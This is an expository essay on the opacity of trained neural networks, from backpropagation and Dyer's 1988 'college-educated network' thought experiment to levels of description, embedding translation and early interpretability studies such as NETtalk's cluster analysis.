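# Why trained neural networks are hard to understand, and whether higher-level functional descriptions can explain them

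## What a trained network is and what makes it opaque

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of simple units joined by weighted connections. Engineers choose an arrangement of units, supply examples, and run a training procedure that adjusts the weights until the outputs are right, instead of writing out the steps of the task themselves. Such networks recognise images and play Go, and large language models, which are also neural networks, write prose and code. Engineers can read every number inside a network, but for most of what a large network does, they cannot explain how those numbers lead to the answer.

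The difficulty predates current systems. In 1988 the AI researcher Michael Dyer imagined a connectionist network, as researchers called neural networks in the 1980s, that has a college education after twenty years of training but that its makers still don't understand scientifically. Whether they could ever understand it depends on whether there is a short description of what its parts do, and whether anyone could check that description against the network.

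### Units, weights and backpropagation

A unit holds one number, its activation, and computes that number from the activations of other units. Each connection carries a weight, which sets how strongly one unit influences another: a positive weight pushes the receiving unit up, a negative one pushes it down. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, gave the rule for a unit j in two steps:

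xⱼ = Σᵢ yᵢ wⱼᵢ

yⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−xⱼ))

The first line adds up the activations yᵢ of the units that feed unit j, each multiplied by its weight wⱼᵢ. The second converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. If two units with activations 1 and 0.5 feed a third through weights 2 and −1, the total is 1.5 and the third unit's activation is about 0.82. Most units also have a bias, an extra weight on a constant input of 1, which makes the unit easier or harder to activate. Simpler networks replace the second line with a threshold, so the unit outputs 1 if the total reaches a fixed value and 0 otherwise.

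Input units receive their activations from outside and output units carry the answer. Any units in between are hidden units. Training starts from random weights and a set of examples, each of which pairs an input with the desired output. The error E is half the sum of (y − d)² over all output units and all examples, where y is the actual activation and d the desired one. Each weight then moves a little in the direction that lowers the error:

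Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w

Here ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error E changes with the weight w, and ε is a small number called the learning rate. Backpropagation efficiently computes ∂E/∂w for every weight by working backwards from the outputs.

Suppose that the unit with activation 0.82 is an output unit and that the desired value is 1. The derivative of the error with respect to its activation is y − d, or −0.18. Multiplying by the slope of the squeezing function, y(1 − y) = 0.15, gives about −0.027 with respect to the unit's total input. For the weight of 2, whose sending unit has activation 1, ∂E/∂w is therefore −0.027, and with ε = 0.5 the weight rises to about 2.014. Multiplying the same −0.027 by each connecting weight gives the derivatives for the two sending units, which are −0.054 and +0.027. More activity in the first would therefore have reduced the error, and more activity in the second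 would have increased it. If the sending units are hidden, they now have error signals, although nobody specified what their activations should be. The backward pass repeats this step for each earlier layer. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, this rule remains the backbone of connectionist research.

### A program and a trained network

A programmer writing a payroll program creates variables for hours and hourly rate, names them, and writes the step that multiplies them. Even if the program is badly written, its parts had a purpose before it ran. Smolensky (1988) observed in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* that a network's weights play the role of the program, and that in many networks a learning procedure sets them. Even during training, nobody specifies what values the hidden units should take.

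The formula for E includes only the output units, so every pattern of hidden activity that produces the right outputs scores equally well. The designer's examples can therefore specify what the network should do without determining how it does it.

People do understand the procedure that produces the weights. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students learn to follow this code in an ordinary course. But the trained network has millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording reported that neither they nor anyone they knew felt they grasped how it worked. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) makes the same distinction between a transparent training procedure and an opaque trained model. However, *How Complexity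 Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) argues that designers with full access to the learning process may still not understand its dynamics. Knowing the rule for one weight update is not enough to know what millions of updates will do together, or what a given hidden unit will come to represent.

### Three ways of not understanding

Someone who says "we do not understand this network" could be describing at least three different problems, and solving one may not help with the others.

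Anyone who has a network's weights can examine its parts, so the network is not opaque in the sense that its parts are hidden. Duede (2022) noted in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that all of the weights, "billions as there may be", can be inspected and used in computation. An investigator can also record the activation of any unit on any input. Many commercial systems are opaque to outsiders in this sense because, as Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) remarked in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, the companies that built them keep the weights and training data to themselves. Publishing the weights would resolve this complaint but not the other two.

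Calling a network opaque may also mean that nobody can tell what it will output without running it. The opposite is a simulatable model, which *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) defines as one that a person can reasonably inspect all at once and use to calculate the output for a given input. Small decision trees meet this definition, but large networks don't. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) uses a less demanding test, taken from the physicist Richard Feynman, which is whether anyone can say something about the network's behaviour without simulating it in detail.

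But hand-written programs can be unpredictable too. David Marr (1982), a computational neuroscientist, complained that often the only way to find out whether one of the hand-written AI programs of his day would handle a case was to run it. People also write computer simulations line by line, and *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) recounts that the philosophical term "epistemic opacity" entered the literature through Paul Humphreys' work on them. Prediction also doesn't require understanding. Someone who has copied down a small network's outputs for all possible inputs can predict it perfectly without having any idea why it behaves as it does.

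The most important complaint about Dyer's network is that we have no explanation of why its outputs follow from its inputs. In a linear regression, each coefficient multiplies a named variable, such as age or income, so a reader can see what it contributes. The expression for a trained network is just as exact, but Duede argues that in general nobody can interpret its terms well enough to see how the parts interact and contribute to the output. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Kathleen Creel. A system is algorithmically transparent if people can establish which high-level rules turn input into output, and structurally transparent if they can see how its parts carry out those rules. On this account, a deep network lacks both kinds of transparency because its algorithm took shape during training. A network is opaque in this strict sense when we can read every weight and activation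 but cannot say what the parts do or why the output follows.

### Levels of description and functional abstraction

An explanation of this kind has to sit somewhere between the task and the weights, and Marr's levels are still the usual way of saying where. He illustrated them with a supermarket cash register. The top level is what the device computes and why. A cash register adds because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods does not matter, and a returned item cancels out. The middle level is the representation and algorithm, for instance decimal numerals and adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The lowest level is the hardware. A child with a pencil and a machine with transistors can follow the same algorithm, and one machine could add by several algorithms. Marr held that the levels constrain each other only loosely,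 so settling one leaves many choices open at the next.

A trained network is relatively well specified at the top and bottom levels. Ku and colleagues observe that people define the training objective explicitly, and that this alone supports some predictions. Language models learn to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, so they should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text. In experiments that Ku and colleagues report, GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29, a number that presumably occurs less often in writing. However, the function the network learns may differ from the training objective, especially on unfamiliar inputs. At the bottom level, all the weights and units are on record, but we lack a description of the algorithm, which no designer chose.

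A functional abstraction describes a system by a few variables and the operations on them, leaving out the units that carry them. It is a candidate for the missing level of description. Marr compared this to the way physicists describe a bottle of gas. They use temperature and pressure, without an equation for every particle, and then try to show that the two descriptions agree. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) summarises an example from 2017, in which Gonçalves and Welchmann trained a network to judge depth from pairs of stereo images. This task requires working out which points in the two images belong together. By tracing the signs and strengths of the weights, they found a strategy that can be described in one sentence without mentioning individual units. The network relied mainly on negative weights that suppress wrong matches, rather than on positive weights that pick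 out right ones.

Lillicrap and Kording doubt that the comparison with a gas extends far, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and keep little trace of their past, whereas brain cells may each be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole history. They think trained networks are much like brains in this respect. Three rules are enough for unbeatable tic-tac-toe, but Go has no known short rule for valuing a position, and a network that recognises thousands of kinds of object has absorbed a large body of facts about the world that nobody should expect to compress. This seems a strong argument against a short description that could replace a large network at its whole task. It is a weaker argument against a short description of one operation, such as suppressing wrong matches, and Lillicrap and Kording themselves accept that such lossy descriptions can be useful.

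A description that leaves out details of a network should be judged by its fidelity, which is how closely it matches the network's behaviour. Fidelity differs from accuracy, which is how often the description gives the correct answer. Suppose a network answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly. A description that gives the correct answer to all 100 matches the network on only 90. A description that gives the network's answer to all 100, including the ten mistakes, is less accurate but more faithful, so it is the better account of the network.

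### One function, two algorithms

Exclusive-or is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A single threshold unit cannot compute it. Such a unit in effect draws a straight line across the plane of the two inputs and outputs 1 on one side. *Learning XOR* (Bland, 1998) explains that no straight line separates (0,1) and (1,0) from (0,0) and (1,1). Two hidden threshold units are enough, and there is more than one way to use them.

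In network A, both hidden units receive the two inputs with weights of 1. One has a threshold of 0.5, so it turns on when at least one input is on (OR). The other has a threshold of 1.5, so it turns on only when both inputs are on (AND). The output unit receives the OR unit's output with weight 1 and the AND unit's output with weight −1. Its threshold is 0.5, so it turns on when OR is true and AND is false.

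In network B, every threshold is 0.5. One hidden unit has weights of 1 and −1, so it turns on when only the first input is on. The other has weights of −1 and 1, so it turns on when only the second input is on. The output unit takes both with weight 1, so either hidden unit can switch it on.

| Inputs | A: OR, AND | A: output | B: first only, second only | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
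| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The output columns are identical, so "it computes exclusive-or" has perfect fidelity to both networks, but the hidden columns show different algorithms. Network A in effect counts the inputs that are on, and when only one is on, its hidden units don't record which. Network B's hidden units do record this, but they don't distinguish two zeros from two ones. If the second hidden unit is held at 0, network A computes OR, while network B outputs 1 only when the first input is on and the second is off. The networks also differ on inputs outside the table, such as (0.4, 0.4), where network A outputs 1 and network B outputs 0. Matching outputs, even on every case in the training set, therefore don't identify the algorithm, and researchers have proved that several algorithms can fit even a single network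 with fixed weights.

Bland counted the ways two hidden threshold units and one output unit can compute exclusive-or. Each unit can compute 14 of the 16 true-or-false functions of two inputs, so the three units allow 14³ = 2,744 combinations, of which 16 compute exclusive-or. These 16 form eight pairs, and the members of a pair differ only in which hidden unit does which job. More generally, a network's outputs stay the same if someone reorders the hidden units in a layer and moves each unit's incoming and outgoing weights with it. A layer of n units has n! orderings, which is more than 3.6 million for ten units. A unit's position therefore carries no meaning, and "the third hidden unit" in one trained network has no particular counterpart in another. Which unit takes which role depends on chance, because training has to begin from unequal random weights. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985)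 explained in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* that hidden units that started out equal would receive equal error signals and could never come to differ.

They also trained networks on exclusive-or hundreds of times. One of their designs had a single hidden unit and direct connections from the inputs to the output. In the solution they worked out by hand, the hidden unit turns on when both inputs are on and cancels the output. After 558 sweeps through the four examples, training produced a different solution, in which the hidden unit turns on when both inputs are off and shuts off the output, while the direct connections keep the output off when both inputs are on. The network had so few weights that they could read this solution from them, and they called it a sort of mirror image of their own.

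Even for a network this small, the obvious interpretation can be wrong. Bland gives a network of smooth units, with nine weights and thresholds in all, whose outputs on the four inputs are within about 0.005 of exclusive-or. If we describe each unit by the true-or-false function it would compute with a sharp threshold, one hidden unit never comes on and the network computes "not both", which matches the real network on every input except (0,0). On that input, the hidden unit's actual output is about 0.38, and its connection to the output unit has a weight of −37, which is enough to keep the network's output near 0.

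## Dyer's college-educated network, 1988

Dyer worked at the University of California, Los Angeles, on programs that read stories and follow arguments. He introduced his imaginary network in *The promise and problems of connectionism*, a short commentary that the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* printed alongside Smolensky's article. He liked that connectionist networks tolerate noise, cope with unfamiliar inputs and show rule-like behaviour without being given explicit rules. But he warned that automatic learning could look like a philosopher's stone for cognitive science, even though someone still has to choose a network's initial connections and the kind and order of its training examples.

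In a two-sentence thought experiment, Dyer imagined submitting enormous quantities of carefully organised data to one gigantic, uniform network, which he called a "connectoplasm", and getting out a network with a college education after twenty years. He allowed that this might be possible in theory but thought it impractical, and said that even if it succeeded, "we wouldn't understand scientifically what we had produced". He therefore concluded that researchers must also pursue top-down approaches.

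### The argument in steps

As premises and a conclusion, the argument runs as follows:

1. In theory, training a large uniform network on enough well-organised data might give it a college education.
2. Such training would be impractical.
3. Even if the training succeeded, we would not understand scientifically what we had produced.
4. Therefore researchers must also pursue top-down approaches, in which they specify high-level tasks and use these to direct the construction of networks.

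Impracticality and lack of understanding are separate reasons for Dyer's conclusion. Companies have since trained language models that do well in university-level examinations, so impracticality is now a weak reason. The argument now depends on the claim about understanding, which Dyer did not defend separately.

He also did not say what scientific understanding would be. Smolensky's contributions to the same issue suggest an answer. He wrote that knowledge is useful to science if many people have access to it, if different people can reliably check whether a conclusion follows, and if using it takes little experience of the subject. In his reply to the commentaries, he took up a related point from Belew, another commentator. Researchers who model an expert with explicit symbols assume that the expert's knowledge has the form of a theory, so finding out what the expert knows is almost the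 same as studying the subject. The knowledge in a network does not have that form. Even if Dyer's network answered every question in a chemistry exam correctly, its weights might not contain any statement of chemistry that a chemist could read and check.

On this reading, the claim about understanding is plausible but modest. Training a network successfully does not by itself explain it, but someone might still find an explanation afterwards by studying the trained network. If so, our lack of understanding is a reason to study trained networks, and not specifically a reason to design networks from the task downwards. To reach his conclusion, Dyer needs a further assumption, such as that we would understand a network better if we had designed it for its task, or that nobody can profitably study a trained network without first analysing the task. He did not argue for either, although his examples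 lend some support to the idea that analysis of the task has to come early.

Dyer thought that if a system acts as if it knows what it is talking about, we should treat it accordingly, so his complaint was not that the network would only seem educated. In *Intentionality and Computationalism* (1990), he answered the philosopher John Searle, who had imagined a person carrying out by hand every step of a program that converses in Chinese, without understanding any Chinese. Dyer replied that our failure to understand the mind we are creating is no reason to deny that it exists. He also described the dispute between connectionism and traditional AI as one over the best languages and metaphors for describing cognition. Computing power could not be at issue, since an ordinary computer can simulate any neural network. Presumably, then, his complaint was that we would have no good description of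 the college-educated network.

### Why Dyer wanted to design from the task

Dyer's commentary gives two examples of tasks that seem to need more than association. In one, John walks into a restaurant, a waiter called Bill comes up, and "after he ordered he brought him the food". Readers know at once that John gets the food. A symbolic program reaches the same answer with a restaurant schema, which is a stored outline of what happens in restaurants, with open roles such as patron and waiter. The program binds John to the role of patron, meaning it records that he fills that role on this occasion. In the schema, the waiter brings food to the patron, so "him" must be John.

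To see why role binding is hard, suppose a simple network has one unit each for John, Bill, patron and waiter. All four units are active whether John is the patron and Bill is the waiter or the other way round, so later parts of the network cannot use this activity to determine who gets the food. The network also needs a way to record which person has which role, including for people who never appeared in its training. Dyer thought the networks of the time could not do this in any reasonable way.

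In Dyer's other example, someone tells a Finn that all Finns are terrible at music, and the Finn is likely to reply, "What about Sibelius?" The Finn must recognise the remark as an opinion and decide whether he agrees. He has probably never heard anyone deny it, so he cannot recall a denial. Dyer suggested that he uses a general strategy. When someone claims that every member of class C has property P, he searches memory for a member of C that lacks P, and he checks the counterexample before saying it. A memory that works only by association would tend to go wrong here, because the items that best match "Finn" and "terrible at music" are Finns who are terrible musicians. Because the strategy requires only a class and a property, it also works for other subjects. For example, someone could use it to rebut the claim that all Norwegians are bad at chess by naming Magnus Carlsen.

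Dyer also worried that teaching a trained uniform network something new can interfere with what it already knows, because one set of weights holds all the associations. To prevent this, the teacher has to go through the original training set again. People, by contrast, often form a new category from a handful of examples. Dyer inferred that a memory must be organised to protect consolidated knowledge as it takes in new information.

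Dyer's accounts of the pronoun and the rebuttal are functional abstractions, and he wanted to use them before training. A designer who knows that the restaurant story requires role binding would build a network whose parts can do something like binding and then train it, as Dyer's own group was doing. Dyer did not want these parts to copy symbolic operations exactly, because the networks would then lose many of their interesting properties.

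Someone who summarises a finished network works in the opposite direction. They start with a network that already performs the task, propose a description, for instance that a certain group of units records who the patron is, and check it against the network. A network designed before training still needs this check, because training scores only the outputs. A part meant for role binding may end up doing something else, and a uniform network may develop role binding that nobody planned. Success at the task is not enough to confirm a description, because a network could answer Dyer's restaurant question correctly by always choosing the person mentioned first. This shortcut would fail on a story that began with the waiter.

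Chandrasekaran, Goel and Allemang, AI researchers at Ohio State University, argued in the same issue that existing networks already depended heavily on design. They followed Marr in asking what information a process starts with, what it must produce, and what kinds of information it must make available along the way. They called these kinds of information "information processing abstractions". Their example was a well-known network from 1986 that turned English verbs into the past tense. Its builders represented each verb by fine-grained features of its sounds, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". The three researchers thought that if the network learned well, the choice of features deserved as much credit as the connectionist machinery. They argued that, in general, choosing the inputs and dividing the network into subnetworks leaves a comparatively small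 problem for training to solve.

They allowed one exception, a network that could start with few such abstractions and still learn its task in a reasonable time. Connectionism could then avoid most of the problem of choosing representations. Dyer's uniform network would qualify if twenty years counts as a reasonable time. Its success would show that engineers can build such a system without a theory of what it does. But they would still lack that theory, and Chandrasekaran, Goel and Allemang thought that finding it was most of the work.

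### Whether one network can read another

Dyer also claimed that knowledge cannot be shared between networks. In a symbolic program, any procedure that can read the notation can use a structure that another procedure has built. A network forms its own patterns of activity during training, and Dyer wrote that one network's patterns will generally be undecipherable to another. He concluded that it is very difficult to move knowledge from one area of memory to another. If he was right, work on one network's patterns might also be of little help to researchers studying the next.

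We should expect incompatible patterns because the position of a hidden unit carries no meaning. But two codes can look unrelated and still have the same structure. For example, one model might represent a text about cats by the vector (1, 0) and a text about dogs by (0.6, 0.8), while another represents them by (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6). Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors agree in direction, and is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Within each model, the cat and dog vectors have a similarity of 0.6. Between the models, the two cat vectors have a similarity of 0, and so do the two dog vectors, even though a quarter turn converts one code exactly into the other.

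In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for common structure of this sort in text-embedding models, which turn passages of text into vectors called embeddings. Passages with similar meanings should get vectors that are close together. Jha and colleagues first compared the models' vectors without any translation. In batches of 8,192 passages, they checked whether a passage's vector in one model was closer to its vector in another model than to any of the other model's vectors for different passages. This was true for about 0% of passages when the models had different backbones, the general-purpose networks from which developers had made them. On average the correct vector ranked between about 4,080th and 4,210th, which is no better than chance and is what Dyer would have predicted. However, between the three models that shared a backbone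 called BERT, the correct vector came first for at least 99% of passages, presumably because these models inherited much of their code from the same starting network.

Jha and colleagues then trained a translator, vec2vec, without showing it two vectors for the same passage. For each pair of models, they gave it one model's vectors for a million passages and the other model's vectors for a million different passages. An adapter for each model converts its vectors into a shared format, a common network processes them, and another adapter converts the result into the target model's format. Training pushes the translated vectors to resemble genuine ones so closely that a second network cannot tell them apart. It also penalises the translator if translating a vector into the other model's format and back changes it, or if translation changes how similar the vectors are to one another.

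When the test passages came from the same collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers as the training data, the translated vector was closest to the correct target for 82% to 100% of them, depending on the pair of models. Accuracy was sometimes much lower on other kinds of text. The table gives the share of correct matches for three pairs.

| Translation | Queries and Wikipedia, untranslated | Queries and Wikipedia, translated | Tweets, translated | Medical records, translated |
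|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR to E5 (different backbones) | 0% | 84% | 53% | 1% |
| Granite to GTR (different backbones) | 0% | 99% | 99% | 60% |
| GTE to Stella (both BERT) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When vectors were translated from GTR to E5, correct matches fell from 84% on the original collection to 1% on medical records. Cosine similarity alone would not reveal this failure, because the average similarity between translated vectors and their correct targets only fell from 0.83 to 0.82. Medical records are probably so similar that a translation can land in the right region without picking out the right record. Even so, the correct record ranked about 1,414th out of 8,192 on average, which is much better than chance. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it from several starting points and selected the best result.

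These results count against the strong reading of Dyer's claim, that each network has a private code nothing outside it can decipher. They support a weaker reading, that one network cannot use an unrelated network's patterns without a trained translator. The evidence is also narrower than the claim. These models all do the same job, and the experiment compared their final outputs, whereas Dyer was thinking of different areas of memory within one system, which may do quite different jobs.

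Translation also does not explain how the models work. Jha and colleagues translated a vector from an unknown model into the format of a model they knew, then compared it with that model's vectors for possible topics. This let them recover information about the original document, such as the topic of an email. It does not show how either model arrived at its vector, and the translator is itself a trained network.

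### What kind of description could exist

Even if investigators can carry findings from one network to another, there may be limits to what they can find, and Smolensky proposed one. He used the term "intuitive processor" for whatever produces skilled behaviour without conscious rule-following, including perception, fluent speech and an expert's hunches. One can describe it at the conceptual level, using the concepts people consciously use for the task, or at the subconceptual level, using individual units and connections. Under his hypothesis 8c, complete, formal and precise descriptions of the intuitive processor are generally tractable only at the subconceptual level.

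Smolensky thought that networks represent each concept as a pattern of activity over many units, and that each unit takes part in many such patterns. The network's equations describe how units affect one another, but they do not directly describe how the pattern for one concept affects the pattern for another. An analyst has to work this out, and can usually do so only approximately. Smolensky thought that conceptual descriptions could still be useful, but that they would leave out some of the processing, describe it informally, or hold only under certain idealisations.

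Smolensky compared the two levels to quantum and classical mechanics. Classical mechanics is not exactly true, but it works well for large, slow objects, and quantum theory explains why. Similarly, a theory of networks should specify when a description in terms of concepts and rules is a good approximation. In his reply to the commentaries, he gave the example of a thermostat whose switch bounces as the temperature crosses the set point. The rule that the heating is on below the set point and off above it is approximately right. The equations for the bouncing should let one derive how long the rule is unreliable after each crossing, and show that it fails altogether if the temperature swings too quickly. He expected rules for networks to become more accurate under certain limiting conditions, for example as the number of units grows or as the overlap between stored patterns shrinks.

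If we had such derivations for Dyer's network, we would be much closer to understanding it scientifically. But Smolensky himself pointed out that the problem is much harder than ordinary physics. He imagined asking a physicist for the paths of 20 particular particles among 10,000, all with different masses and with 500,000 different forces between them. The physicist would probably assume equal masses and random forces, calculate an average, and tell anyone who wanted more to use a computer. Lillicrap and Kording later doubted the comparison between networks and gases for much the same reason.

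Several commentators objected to the emphasis on complete and precise description. Dietrich and Fields argued that anyone willing to commit the resources can calculate a higher-level description from a lower-level one, as precisely as they like. Smolensky answered that they had ignored the word "tractable". He doubted that such descriptions would be manageable enough for building models, making predictions and giving explanations, though he did not deny that they exist in principle. His answer seems right, but it turns hypothesis 8c into a claim about what people can manage, which could change with better tools.

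Cleland, a philosopher, questioned whether the most complete description is the one that explains. In an example she took from Hilary Putnam, a cubical peg slightly less than an inch wide passes through a square hole one inch wide but not through a round hole one inch across. The explanation is that the peg and board are rigid and the peg fits only the square hole. Someone might be able to deduce the same result from the positions and forces of all the particles, but that would hide the reason for it. Van Gulick similarly argued that we should ask at which level we find insightful generalisations, not at which level exact description is possible. Smolensky replied that both questions matter, because the answer about exactness determines how researchers should build networks.

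Van Gulick's question seems the more important one for Dyer's problem. The weights and equations of the college-educated network already give us a complete and precise description of it. Freeman, a physiologist who modelled the brain's olfactory system, showed how little such a description can help. He accepted hypothesis 8c on condition that "complete" referred to the equations and not to their solutions. He reported that he and his colleagues had written the equations for an artificial model that reproduced brain waves, and had all its parameter values, but could predict its detailed output no better than they could predict the brain's.

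The subconceptual level is also hard to interpret. Dreyfus and Dreyfus described a way to give any hidden unit a meaning, by treating a given level of its activity as representing the set of all inputs that produce it. This always works, but the set may correspond to nothing a person would recognise, and it may depend on the rest of the input in complicated ways. Smolensky agreed that the features networks develop for themselves are often obscure and dependent on context. He wrote in his reply that the processes are clean and the interpretations messy at the level of units, and that the reverse is true at the level of concepts.

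Critics of connectionism were more optimistic about high-level description. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, also published in 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn defended what they called the Classical view, that thinking consists of operations on structured symbols. Their main evidence was that abilities to think related thoughts come together. Someone who can think that John saw Mary can also think that Mary saw John, as one would expect if both thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement. They concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level where it represents the world. Networks might still describe the neural machinery that implements a symbolic system, as circuits implement a computer program, and they thought the usual arguments for connectionism made sense only on this reading. Both sides agreed that networks can implement symbolic machines,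 since one can build any ordinary computing device out of threshold units.

Smolensky rejected the view that networks strictly implement symbolic programs, in which case the program would describe a network's higher-level behaviour exactly and anyone who had it could ignore the units. He also rejected the opposite view, that symbolic theories will disappear from science. He told Dyer that he had no substantial disagreement with Dyer's comments, and he agreed that networks need the ingredients that make symbolic computation powerful. But he wanted networks to realise these ingredients in their own way, with symbolic rules describing the result approximately, and he admitted that it would be some time before anyone knew whether this could work.

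If Dyer's network implements a symbolic program, an investigator who finds that program should be able to explain all of the network's reasoning, including its mistakes. If Smolensky is right, every such program will fail somewhere, and the investigator must also work out where. Neither view provides a method for finding the program. Fodor and Pylyshyn's arguments concern what any thinking system must contain, so someone who accepted all of them would still have to discover which symbols this network uses and which of its millions of weights encode them.

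## What researchers found inside the first trained networks, 1986 to 1996

By 1988, researchers had trained networks and started looking inside them, though these were much smaller than Dyer's college-educated network, which nobody could build at the time. According to a 1988 chapter in *Perspectives in Memory Research*, even the simplest networks behave in ways that are hard to describe analytically, so much of the research was exploratory.

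### Reading the weights directly

In the smallest networks, people could read a complete explanation from the weights. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network with six inputs, two hidden units and one output unit to detect whether a row of six zeros and ones is symmetrical about its middle. After 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible rows, the first hidden unit had these weights from the six inputs, in order:

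14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6, −14.2

Each weight into the first hidden unit has the same size as its mirror image and the opposite sign. The inputs from the two halves of a symmetrical row cancel, and the unit's negative bias keeps it off. The second hidden unit has almost exactly the same weights with the signs reversed, so it stays off too. The output unit has a positive bias, so it comes on unless a hidden unit suppresses it.

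The sizes 3.6, 7.2 and 14.2 are roughly in the ratio 1:2:4, so each of the eight possible left halves produces a different sum, which only its mirror image can cancel. For the row 110001, the first hidden unit receives 14.2 − 3.6 − 14.2 = −3.6. The second receives about +3.6, so it turns on and switches the output off. This account covers all 64 rows, and a reader can check it by hand.

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, analysed a larger network that learned two family trees, one English and one Italian. Each had twelve people and the same arrangement of marriages and children. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", the network had to turn on the output units for everyone who fitted, in this case both of Colin's aunts. It had 24 input units for people and 12 for relationships, and each group fed its own six hidden units. Those twelve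 hidden units fed a central layer of twelve, followed by a layer of six and then 24 output units, which makes 576 weights without the biases. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 such facts in the trees.

Because each person had a separate input unit, nothing in the input marked Colin as English or young. This made the first layer of weights easy to read, since the weight from Colin's input unit to a hidden unit is exactly what Colin contributes to that unit. Hinton found that the network had learned features it was never given. One of the six hidden units for people mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another coded a person's generation, with an intermediate activity for the middle generation, and a third coded the branch of the family.

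None of the six units coded a person's sex, which surprised Hinton at first. He explained that the twelve relationships already determine the sex of the answer, since an aunt is female no matter whose aunt she is. Knowing the sex of the first person therefore adds nothing, although it would have helped if he had included a relationship such as "spouse". Someone designing the features by hand might well have included sex. In *What Connectionist Models Learn* (1990), Hanson and Burr argued that networks are distinctively valuable because researchers can use them to study how learning and representation interact. The missing feature is a small example of this interaction, because it depends on which relationships the training set includes.

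To make the weights easier to interpret, Hinton shrank every weight by 0.2% after each update. Weights that did little to reduce the error shrank towards zero, so the size of a remaining weight indicated how useful it was. But the shrinking also changed what the network learned, sometimes splitting a function between two units when one could have performed it. This happened because shrinking favours a small sum of squared weights, and two weights of w/2 have a sum of squares of w²/2, compared with w² for a single weight of w.

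There is some evidence that the network used the features Hinton found. Apart from the nationality unit, most of the units that encoded people did not distinguish between the two families, so an English person and the Italian in the same position in the family tree had similar codes. When Hinton tested the network on the four facts he had held back, it slightly activated the corresponding person in the other family every time, as expected if the shared code influenced the answer. It got all four facts right in one run and three in a second run from different starting weights. These results are encouraging, but four facts make a very small test.

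Hinton's labels also cover only the first hidden layer. He suggested that units in later layers could perform "micro-inferences". He gave the hypothetical example of a unit that turns on when the first person is old and the relationship requires two people of the same age, and then activates the unit for "old" in the answer. He also remarked that scientists would not normally be satisfied with a theory that consisted of a very large number of statistical laws and required heavy computation to make predictions. Dyer made a similar complaint about his college-educated network.

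### NETtalk and cluster analysis

*Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) describes NETtalk, a network with 203 input units, 80 hidden units, 26 output units, and 18,629 weights and thresholds. It received seven letters at a time and had to give the phoneme, or speech sound, for the middle letter. After 50 passes through 1,024 words of a child's recorded speech, it chose the right phoneme 95% of the time. It scored 78% on another 439 words from the same child, so it had done more than memorize the training words.

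Researchers could learn little about how NETtalk worked from its individual weights. Sejnowski and Rosenberg added a random amount between −0.5 and 0.5 to every weight, and performance hardly changed, even though the weights averaged only 0.8 in magnitude. They reported that no single connection or unit was essential. A description of NETtalk would therefore have to refer to patterns across many units.

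Rosenberg (1987), in *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations*, looked for such patterns with hierarchical cluster analysis. He used a version of the network with a separate output unit for each phoneme. The original output units stood for features of speech, such as the position of the tongue, which would have told the network in advance which phonemes were alike. The analysis had five steps:

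1. Run the trained network on 1,000 new words, with learning switched off, and record the 80 hidden activations for each letter.
2. For each of 48 phonemes, average the records from all the letters that the network correctly pronounced that way. This gives a list of 80 numbers for each phoneme.
3. Calculate the correlation r between the lists for every pair of phonemes, and use 1 − r as the distance between them.
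4. Merge the two closest phonemes into a cluster.
5. Calculate the distance from this cluster to everything else, as the average distance between members, and merge the closest pair again. Repeat until only one cluster is left.

To see how this works, suppose there are only four phonemes, with these distances:

| | ee | ay | t | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ee | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| ay | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
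| t | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 |
| d | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |

The first merge joins "ee" and "ay", which are 0.2 apart. The second joins "t" and "d", which are 0.3 apart, because the first cluster is farther from both (0.85 from "t" and 0.95 from "d"). The last merge joins the two clusters at their average distance of 0.9. The resulting tree shows two tight pairs with a large gap between them. The procedure always produces a tree, even from random numbers, so the evidence comes from the sizes of the gaps and from whether the groups match something the analyst did not put in.

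In Rosenberg's tree, the largest division separated vowels from consonants, with two exceptions. The vowels then divided by whether the tongue is towards the front of the mouth or further back, and after that by its height. Most consonants grouped by spelling instead. For example, one cluster contained the sounds that the letter "t" usually stands for.

Rosenberg first thought the network had built a model of how people produce vowels. Its errors seemed to support this, since it tended to confuse vowels with similar tongue positions. But he discovered that tongue position, and to some extent height, was already largely present in the simple correspondences between vowels and their spellings. A network that had learned only which letters tend to spell which vowels might therefore produce much the same tree, so the clusters, though real, were not enough to tell which description was right.

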